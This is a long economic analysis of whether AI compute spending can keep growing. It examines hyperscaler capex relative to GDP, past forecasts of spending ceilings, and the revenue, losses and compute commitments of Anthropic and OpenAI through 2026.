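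Owners of older chips have found uses for them. CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s, which came out in 2020, that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that freely downloadable models will keep older GPUs busy, because these models complete a task for about a fifth of the price of comparable closed models. Both companies gain if people believe old chips keep their value. As Rajgopal stresses, a chip that still works doesn't prove the original purchase paid off. Once a company owns a chip, it makes sense to rent it out for anything above its running costs.

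The rental evidence counts strongly against a three-year life for chips under present conditions. It is much weaker evidence about a crash, when labs would rent fewer chips just as the hyperscalers' new data centers opened. The price of old chips could then fall very quickly.

### When the spending might break

Predictions of a break have so far come too early. Cahn saw a tipping point in June 2024, and Covello's two-year deadline passed in 2026, yet capex has more than tripled since 2024. They may still be right about the returns, but a lab could have trained several generations of models in the meantime.

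The economist Paul Krugman expects the money for AI investment to run out soon. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (Krugman, 2026), he predicted in October that companies would postpone or cancel many of their announced projects. He argues that the biggest companies can no longer pay for everything from their profits, and that lenders are getting nervous because AI seems unlikely to earn enough. He also expects public hostility to AI to hinder the projects.

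S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that capex is now higher relative to depreciation than at the peak of the dot-com boom, but S&P Global does not yet see the kind of financing that made that boom fragile. The high ratio also signals a risk to future profits, because most of the depreciation on the new hardware has yet to be recorded. The research firm GlobalData thinks 2027 could be a critical test (Gibson (2026), in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*).

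If businesses still can't profit from AI, Covello thinks the hyperscalers might moderate their spending slightly to recover some free cash flow, but he does not forecast a collapse. He would rather own the hyperscalers' shares than the chipmakers'. Even a modest cut would matter to labs whose compute bills have been tripling or quadrupling every year.

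## The view that spending growth must slow even if AI pays

A third view is that labs whose compute bills triple or quadruple every year would run into trouble even if the critics were wrong about what AI can earn. Customers could pay well and investors could stay keen, but the bills would still grow far faster than the economy that has to cover them. Spending need not crash and could stay very high for decades, but it can't keep multiplying, and the limit may be only a few years away.

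### How soon a growing bill reaches its limit

The time left depends on four numbers:

t = ln(sG ÷ C) ÷ ln g

C is a company or industry's annual spending, and g is the factor by which it grows each year (1.7 for 70% growth). G is GDP, and s is the largest share of GDP the spending could plausibly take, so sG is the ceiling in dollars. Because growth compounds, the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, to find how many years spending takes to reach that ceiling.

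The hyperscalers will spend roughly $755 billion on capex in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that their capex is growing about 70% a year. If the ceiling is 6% of a $31.5 trillion economy, or $1,890 billion, spending can grow 2.5-fold before reaching it. At 70% a year, that takes ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1.7 = 0.92 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.7 years. Six percent is a generous ceiling, close to the 6.6% of US GDP at which the housing boom peaked in 2005, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026).

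OpenAI's compute bill is much smaller, at $50 billion in 2026, but it is tripling every year. A ceiling of 1% of GDP, or $315 billion, is 6.3 times as large, and at that growth rate the bill would reach it in ln 6.3 ÷ ln 3, or again about 1.7 years. Anthropic's bill, now almost $40 billion at an annual rate and quadrupling every year, would reach it in 1.5 years.

| Yearly bill | Ceiling | Time at recent growth | Time at slower growth |
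|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex, $755 billion | 6% of GDP | 1.7 years (70% a year) | 2.7 years (40% a year) |
| Hyperscaler capex, $755 billion | 12% of GDP | 3.0 years | 4.8 years |
| One lab's compute, $50 billion | 1% of GDP | 1.7 years (tripling) | 2.7 years (doubling) |
| One lab's compute, $50 billion | 2% of GDP | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |

Nobody knows the right ceiling, but the table shows that doubling it gives the hyperscalers only another 1.3 years before they reach it, and a lab less than eight months.

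The definition of spending matters more. The hyperscalers' capex is worldwide and includes things other than AI. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) counts only AI-related data centers, computers and networking equipment in the United States, and finds that they came to about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. From that level, 70% annual growth would take 3.8 years to reach 6%, in late 2029 rather than 2028.

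Investors in private companies would probably reach their limit before the economy did. American AI startups are on course to raise about $498 billion in 2026, or 1.6% of GDP. Two labs each spending 1% of GDP would need $630 billion a year from investors and customers combined.

Wall Street already expects spending to level off. Slok reports a consensus forecast that hyperscaler capex will be roughly 3% of GDP each year from 2027 to 2029. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* estimates that AI capex growth fell from 85% in 2024 to 76% in 2026 and projects that it will keep falling through 2030. Even if capex reached the $4 trillion that one technology chief executive has suggested for 2030, it would grow only about 52% a year from the 2026 guidance.

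There is some reason to doubt these forecasts, though. AllianceBernstein also notes that companies raised their capex plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026. Capex growth had not slowed by the third quarter of 2026.

### Earlier forecasts of a ceiling

People have been making this argument since well before the boom. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold a year. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away".

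Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how far away they were. Computing was getting cheaper by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The most expensive one so far, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had probably cost about $10 million. Carey assumed that the US government could spend at most 1% of GDP on one experiment, then $200 billion, and found that the trend would get there in five to six years. A private company would reach its limit after 3.5 to 4.5 years. Carey set that limit at $20 billion, about the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google. Even chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would extend the trend by only three or four years. (Carey's footnotes turn one of the rates upside down, and correcting this brings the dates forward by a few months.)

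The trend broke long before it reached either limit. In 2022, Epoch AI found that training compute had been doubling every six months since the start of the deep learning era, which is fourfold growth a year instead of tenfold. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while the old trend would have led to more than 100,000 times as much within five years. Carey had called the dates upper bounds, so the forecast was right. The $20 billion limit for a private company has held up less well. OpenAI will spend two and a half times that on compute in 2026, although only part of it will go to any one model.

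Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a slowdown into her 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Hadshar quotes her assumptions in a comparison of that forecast with a 2022 forecasting tournament. Cotra expected spending on the most expensive training run to double about every six months, reaching $1 billion by 2025. After that it would double about every two years, reaching $100 billion by 2040. Eventually spending would grow no faster than the largest national economy, and a single run would never cost more than about 1% of that economy's GDP.

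Cotra based the 1% limit on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Epoch AI puts their most expensive years at 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, so a training run at the limit would take a larger share of GDP than either project did in its peak year.

Her forecast of a $1 billion training run looks a year or two early, which is close for a forecast made when GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in February 2026, also says she came close on companies' willingness to spend. Her largest error was assuming that better training methods would cut the computing needed for a given result much more slowly than they did. But she expected spending growth to slow after 2025 to a doubling every two years, or about 40% a year, and this has not begun. The labs' compute bills are growing by 200% or more a year.

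The tournament forecasters of 2022 made the opposite mistake. Some noticed that costs had already fallen short of Carey's trend, which implied an experiment costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021, when GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. They concluded that costs had flattened out. One team's median forecast for the most expensive experiment by the end of 2024 was $25 million, less than the estimated cost of GPT-4's final training run in 2023.

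*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated Carey's exercise using the rental price of Google's chips. A model that kept to the old trend would have cost over $450 million to train at the end of 2021. Training costs would have passed the Apollo program's annual budget (about $450 billion, scaled to today's economy) in October 2024, and US GDP in June 2026. If the computing that a dollar buys doubled every two years, costs would still pass GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later.

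They also estimated that by the end of 2025, training one model that followed the trend would take every AI chip in every data center for three years. If the chip supply were ten times their estimate, the trend would reach that point a year later.

They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They were right, since June 2026 has passed and the most expensive run probably still costs around $1 billion. They also correctly predicted that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly. But they expected progress to depend less on "more compute" and more on better algorithms and specialized applications. Instead, the labs bought computing on a scale few people had imagined in 2022. The ceiling argument correctly ruled out tenfold growth but gave no reason to expect fourfold growth to end soon.

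If costs grow more slowly, they would take much longer to exceed US GDP. According to Fortune (2024), Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, warned in 2023 that the hardware for training one model could theoretically cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s. The formula gives the same result. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy. If that price grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for the cost of training runs, it would pass US GDP of $31.5 trillion after 12 years, in 2035. It would reach 1% of GDP in about 2030. Heim thought a run costing that much would need to produce "quite good" capabilities.

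### How much of the world's computing the labs already use

A lab can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's version of the ceiling argument, published in May 2026, depends on how long labs can keep doing so. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

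The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into computing by estimating which Nvidia chips OpenAI was using. The mix matters a lot because a gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to do the work of 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bill came to 1.64 million.

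Anthropic's figure is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival with reasons to misstate the number, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median of 1.2 million H100-equivalents and a range of 0.84 million to 1.72 million. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, which points to the lower part of the range, although Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added much of its capacity late in the year. An Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic suggests a higher figure, since it alone held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere.

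The world total is uncertain too. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. If chips take three months to start running, about 16 million were in use and the two labs' share was 18%. If they take six months, 12 million were in use and the share was 24%. Counting the computing power that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers would raise the share a little further.

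OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Suppose the two labs start with 20% and keep growing at those rates. Their share is then multiplied by 4 ÷ 3 every year, and the same kind of formula applies:

- to reach 40%: ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) = 2.4 years
- to reach 80%: ln 4 ÷ ln(4/3) = 4.8 years

The room for growth runs out sooner if other frontier labs grow as fast. If the five largest labs together had a 45% share at the end of 2025, they would reach 80% in two years.

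Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and says that the data are too thin for a stable trend. OpenAI's plans suggest slightly slower growth. It has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, and 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in the two years to 2025. Much of the remaining computing is also committed under long-term contracts, though labs can sometimes buy access to it. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX added no chips to the world's supply, but it gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s that xAI had been using.

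Once the labs use most of the supply of AI computing, they can grow only as fast as that supply does. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require AI capex to more than double every year, even with better chips. A dollar has historically bought about 30% more AI computing each year, and if that is the only gain, spending would eventually have to triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1). Epoch AI starts from about $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027. Doubling every year would take that to $8 trillion in 2030, a quarter of today's US GDP.

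This argument is stronger than the earlier ones because it doesn't depend on picking a ceiling for a single training run. It starts from growth rates the labs have achieved and shows that most of their advantage over the rest of the industry is temporary. Its dates are uncertain, however, since a two-lab share of 15% instead of 24% would give the labs another 1.6 years.

### If AI makes the economy grow faster

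Defenders of continued growth reply that the ceiling could rise. All the dates above assume a fixed economy, and AI good enough to justify the spending might also make the economy grow much faster. If GDP grows by a factor h each year, the formula becomes:

t = ln(sG ÷ C) ÷ ln(g ÷ h)

If the economy grew 20% a year, a rate that some models of AI-driven growth produce, hyperscaler spending would reach 6% of GDP in 2.6 years instead of 1.7. OpenAI's spending would reach 1% in 2.0 years instead of 1.7. Even such rapid growth would delay these thresholds by less than a year, because 20% is still small next to spending growth of 70% or 200%. Carey similarly argued that the 2018 trend could have lasted much more than a decade only if economic output grew tenfold or more every year.

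The reply is stronger if AI also leads people to invest a larger share of what they produce. If AI capex could reach a quarter of GDP, it could keep growing 70% a year for 4.4 years in an economy that wasn't growing, or 6.7 years in one growing 20% a year. The latter would delay the slowdown until about 2033, by which time AI might have changed the economy too much for any of these formulas to apply.

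But the extra output would have to arrive before the spending that depends on it, which is difficult because, on recent trends, capex reaches 6% of GDP in 2028 or 2029. Enough of the gains would also have to reach the labs as revenue or new investment. Epoch AI accepts that faster economic growth could keep the trend going, but thinks the acceleration would have to be dramatic.

### Slower growth is not a halt

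Even if spending slowed, the labs would have more computing power every year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, from roughly 7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million. If spending were frozen at its 2025 level, each dollar bought 30% more every year, and no old chips were retired, the stock would still grow by 87% in 2026, 60% in 2027 and 49% in 2028. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall", even if the labs' growth slows around 2029.

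Final training runs could keep getting larger for a while after growth in a lab's total compute slowed, because the lab could move chips to them from experiments. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, giving them all of that compute would allow fivefold annual growth for only another 1.4 years, and the lab would have to stop its experiments.

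Better algorithms would also soften the effect of a slowdown. According to estimates in Astral Codex Ten's review, the computing used for frontier models grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms make it three times as efficient, which gives a combined gain of about 10.7-fold. If growth in computing dropped to 1.5-fold and efficiency kept improving at the same pace, the combined gain would still be 4.5-fold. Efficiency might improve more slowly, though, because researchers need computing to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

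The slowdown might also be gradual because larger projects take longer to show returns. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and seeing what it earns. A lab can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a large data center takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors facing uncertain returns prefer to expand in steps and check the results of each, so longer waits mean slower growth. Epoch AI estimated that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

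So far the labs' spending growth has sped up instead. OpenAI's compute spending had been growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made that estimate, and it is roughly tripling in 2026. Longer waits may still slow the labs later, because much of the capacity they use now was ordered before the largest projects began.

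## Whether AI labs' revenue covers their computing bills

If a lab's revenue covers its computing costs, it can keep training models even after investors stop funding it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times its computing costs. OpenAI's revenue was probably less than its computing costs, so it still needs investors to fund much of its training.

### What Anthropic earns

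Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its costs rose much more slowly. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

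| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

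(The first-quarter dollar figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable donations.)

The trend reversed in the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue rose 47% and its compute costs rose 77%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic blames the loss mainly on that expensive short-term capacity and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. If the short-term capacity cost 50% more than long-term capacity, as in the earlier example, compute costs would have risen only about 47% at the long-term price, the same as revenue.

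The third quarter therefore looks more like a problem of price and timing than a collapse in the economics. But Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic admits it has underestimated its computing needs before, so the problem could happen again.

Serving customers accounts for a small part of Anthropic's computing bill. Kahn puts that cost at $2.4 billion in the first half, or 15% of revenue. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but Anthropic spent only $8.9 billion on all computing in those six months, so the $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs. Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends largely on how much it chooses to spend on developing its next models.

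Anthropic also has less revenue available for computing than its reported total suggests. Nearly half of that total comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through the clouds. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of those sales, for example, they would receive almost a tenth of Anthropic's revenue before it paid for anything else.

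### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose an investor lends a lab $10 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $10 billion at the time. If the lab's valuation then triples, the promised shares are worth $30 billion. Accountants treat the note as a debt that has grown by $20 billion, so the lab reports a $20 billion loss without spending any money. Once the note converts, the debt disappears. The real cost falls on the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company.

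A further $8.8 billion of the first-half loss came from similar revaluations. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025 was also an accounting charge. Net losses this large are nearly useless for judging whether Anthropic can pay for its computing, because they grow as investors become more optimistic.

Cash flow is a better guide. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half, whereas they used $1.5 billion a year earlier. Some of the $3.9 billion was probably interest on investors' money. The operating loss and the two revaluations together exceed the net loss by roughly $1 billion, so Anthropic must have had about that much other income.

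At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic has spent very little of its investors' money. That is true so far, but most of the money had arrived in the previous six months, when financing brought in $110.8 billion. By the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, and in November it raised a record $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

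### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports an operating loss of about $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $21 billion, or $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent $1.03.

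OpenAI's computing costs alone probably exceeded its revenue. The company expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter.

Reports conflict on OpenAI's run-rate revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year). It was above $40 billion in August, according to You and Bye. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it was nearing $70 billion, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of both September and November. The lower figure fits third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion better. At $70 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving only $4.2 billion for July and August combined, when sales were already running at well over $3 billion a month. The $70 billion may include sales that OpenAI doesn't count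 as revenue.

OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August, and its compute spending has been growing at about the same rate. If both keep tripling, the gap between them triples too. Anthropic's position improved because its revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, while its compute costs grew roughly fivefold.

OpenAI has also promised to pay for far more computing than it uses now. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, three and a half times its current run-rate revenue.

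OpenAI is now seeking up to $20 billion in new capital at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, both less than it sought in September, and has postponed its stock market listing until the first half of 2027. At the third quarter's rate of loss, $20 billion would last less than six months. The $122 billion it raised in early 2026 would last almost three years, or longer if much of the loss is stock-based pay, which uses no cash. But losses will grow if the computing bill keeps tripling.

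### How a lab can lose money on profitable models

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that a lab can lose money even if its underlying business is good. In an August 2025 interview with Stripe president John Collison, he suggested treating each model as a separate company that spends money on training in one year and earns it back the next. The lab as a whole still loses money because by then it is paying for a successor that costs several times more.

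Suppose every model earns twice its training cost in the year after training, once the lab has paid to run it for customers. The first model costs $1 billion in 2024, and each new one costs four times as much as the last, until the lab stops increasing the budget in 2027. (All these amounts are invented.)

| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on the next model | Lab's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
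| 2024 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| 2026 | $8 billion | $16 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2027 | $32 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion |

Every model doubles its money, but the lab's losses grow each year until it stops spending more on training. A short formula covers the general case:

yearly profit = (m − g) × C

Here C is what the lab spent on last year's model, m is the dollars that model earns per dollar of training, and g is the next model's cost as a multiple of C. A single model pays for itself if m is above 1, but the lab makes a profit only if m is above g. In the example m is 2, so in 2027 the lab would break even if it doubled its training budget and lose $32 billion if it quadrupled the budget again.

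Anthropic's accounts fit this argument fairly well. In the first half of 2026 it earned $13.9 billion after the cost of serving customers, over three times Epoch AI's estimate of its spending on research compute in all of 2025. That money also has to cover staff and the cloud providers' share of sales, and some of the work behind the models happened before or after 2025. Even so, revenue from Anthropic's recent models has very probably covered their computing costs. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether the same is true of its models. Its loss could mean that m is below g, which is the situation Amodei described, or that m is below 1, which would be much worse.

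The weak point is the assumption that m stays the same when a lab stops raising its training budget. If rivals keep training bigger models, the lab's customers may leave, and it will have to start raising its budget again or lose revenue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build its own successors, which suggests that Anthropic is unlikely to cut research soon.

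If all the labs slowed down together, each would be less likely to be overtaken. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt them. But if the labs' models were similar, customers could more easily switch to the cheapest, which would lower m for every lab. Amodei's argument explains why a growing lab can lose money without being a bad business, but it doesn't guarantee that the lab will become profitable when its growth ends.

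### Slower growth since the summer

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Technology companies with over $1 billion of revenue very rarely double it in a year, as You and Bye point out.

Revenue growth has been weaker in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. At the lower rate, its revenue would still grow 4.6-fold in a year, slightly faster than its compute spending has been growing. However, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and the average for the whole quarter was only $68 billion, so growth had probably slowed further by September. OpenAI's run-rate revenue didn't grow in October and November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections.

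Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slowdown partly on a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If those are the causes, growth should recover, and Mowshowitz expected it to in the fourth quarter. But OpenAI's standstill came in the autumn, after its own models had improved, so neither cause can explain the whole slowdown.

In August, You and Bye had suggested that coding agents may have produced only a single burst of growth, a less encouraging explanation close to the "sugar high" that Thompson discussed. OpenAI's revenue growth followed a similar pattern after ChatGPT's launch, slowing from more than tenfold in 2023 to about threefold in 2024. Another burst might need AI that can take over large projects or office work outside programming.

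Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline. It is especially exposed to cuts in customer spending because 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from charges based on use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Subscriptions brought in most of the rest. By the company's measure, customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September. They can cut back just as quickly. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue, so losing even one or two would hurt the company.

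Anthropic could also lose revenue by enforcing its usage policies. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking them.

### Price cuts

Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have risen by $6.0 billion if prices had not fallen. Prices fell because new models were cheaper and customers' contracts included discounts.

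Open-weight models, which are free to download, could push prices down much further. Ornn estimates that they complete a task for about a fifth of the price of comparable closed models. This competition could hurt Anthropic even if it kept its customers. With the same usage and costs, a 15% price cut would have wiped out its $2.5 billion adjusted profit for the third quarter, and a 30% cut would have led to a $2.6 billion loss.

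Customers use more AI when it gets cheaper, and labs keep finding ways to run models at lower cost. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in a quarter when it was cutting prices. The evidence so far suggests some pressure on prices but not a price war. A lab without a clear lead in quality would be much less protected from that pressure, since it couldn't charge several times as much as an open-weight rival for similar work.

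### Bills fixed years ahead

Anthropic's commitments have grown even faster than its sales. At the end of 2025 it had committed to $54.6 billion of minimum purchases and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. At the end of June 2026 the figures were $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion, and new or amended agreements after that added about $245 billion.

That speed is one reason published totals differ so much. Dina's figure of $518 billion comes from a September draft of the prospectus. Adding the June totals and the later agreements gives $832 billion, but the categories overlap. Parekh and Mowshowitz both arrived at roughly $800 billion. Forlini's lower range, $542 billion to $567 billion, combines one group of contracts with an estimate for Google chips that Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments.

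Anthropic has since published an official total of $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments in its November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments that have no fixed dollar amount. However, about $213.8 billion of the slightly lower total published a week earlier came from deals that can still end early or depend on conditions not yet met.

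Customers have promised Anthropic far less. At the end of June, it had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of sales that it had yet to deliver.

The table gives a rough calculation of what would happen from October 2026 to the end of 2030 if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and it bought no computing beyond its commitments.

| | Total over 4¼ years |
|---|---|
| Revenue, at the third quarter's rate | $288 billion |
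| Purchase and lease commitments | $452 billion |
| Other costs, at the third quarter's rate, without pay in shares | $78 billion |
| Shortfall | about $240 billion |

The $146.6 billion Anthropic had available in September and the $81.3 billion from its listing come to $228 billion, which would cover nearly all of that shortfall. Anthropic may receive less from the listing, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also allows existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. Still, Anthropic could survive several years without growth. To cover everything from sales, it would need to average about $125 billion of revenue a year, less than twice its current rate.

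Anthropic seems to have planned for weak demand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company buys computing on the assumption that demand will be near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, meaning that it expects demand to be higher nine times out of ten. He worried about buying too little as well as too much, since a lab without enough capacity loses customers to its rivals.

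But Anthropic would find it harder to keep up the recent growth in training than to survive. After the first year, its computing commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, three times its current compute bill. If the bill kept quadrupling, it would pass that level before the end of 2027. Anthropic would then have to sign much larger contracts, which it could not pay for if its revenue stayed flat.

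### Demand for tokens

The best reason to expect revenue to keep rising is that labs can't yet serve everyone who wants to use their models. Labs usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. If demand and supply started out equal, then after a year customers would want 2.5 to 3.3 times as many tokens as labs could supply.

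Anthropic describes a similar shortage in its prospectus, saying that customers have consistently wanted more than its computing could provide. The claim is more believable because Anthropic was willing to pay a premium for $5 billion of short-term capacity and because rental prices for older chips have risen. A lab with such unmet demand can fill new data centers as soon as they open.

When demand for tokens grows tenfold, revenue may grow by less. If customers used ten times as many tokens but the price per token fell by two thirds, revenue would grow only 3.3-fold. Some of the demand also comes from users of free versions. A severe shortage of computing is hard to reconcile with two months of flat revenue at OpenAI, unless the company had no spare computing to sell or was cutting its prices.

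The shortage also raises the labs' costs, as it did for Anthropic in the third quarter. Anthropic could avoid some of the increase by moving chips from research to paying customers, but that would leave less computing for training its next model.

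## Whether cloud companies can finance the hardware

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they can train larger models only if cloud companies keep buying hardware before it is needed. Until 2025 the five biggest cloud companies paid for most of this hardware with cash from their businesses. They now spend more than their businesses generate and make up the difference with bonds, leases, private loans and new shares. Four of the five could probably keep this up for several years, but Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI, is much less able to.

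### Spending more than the business brings in

A company's operating cash flow is the cash its business generates before it buys long-lived assets. If capital expenditure is larger than that, free cash flow is negative, and the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. In the third quarter of 2025, America's largest technology companies for the first time spent more on capital expenditure than they earned from operations, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog.

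The year 2026 will probably be the first full year in which the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex) exceeds their operating cash flow. In September, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a real estate professor at Columbia Business School, projected that they would spend $800.5 billion on capex in 2026 and generate $707.1 billion of operating cash flow. They would have to find the remaining $93.4 billion elsewhere, as EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) explains. The capex figure includes projects unrelated to AI but excludes the data centers that the companies lease.

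Wall Street analysts expect the five companies' capex to exceed their operating cash flow in each fiscal year from 2026 to 2028, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). S&P Global Market Intelligence, which compiles the analysts' forecasts, reported in December 2026 that the companies would spend $5.8 trillion on capex from 2026 to 2030, up from $5.3 trillion in its August estimate.

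The companies' expected finances are also getting worse. After their autumn results, analysts added $189 billion to expected capex for those three years but only $102 billion to expected operating cash flow. Between August and November, they raised their forecast of the companies' combined net debt (borrowing minus cash) from $231 billion to $311 billion for fiscal 2027, and from $141 billion to $285 billion for fiscal 2028. The forecasts are not fully consistent, because net debt falls slightly in 2028 while free cash flow is still negative. Share sales could explain that, or the averages may come from different groups of analysts.

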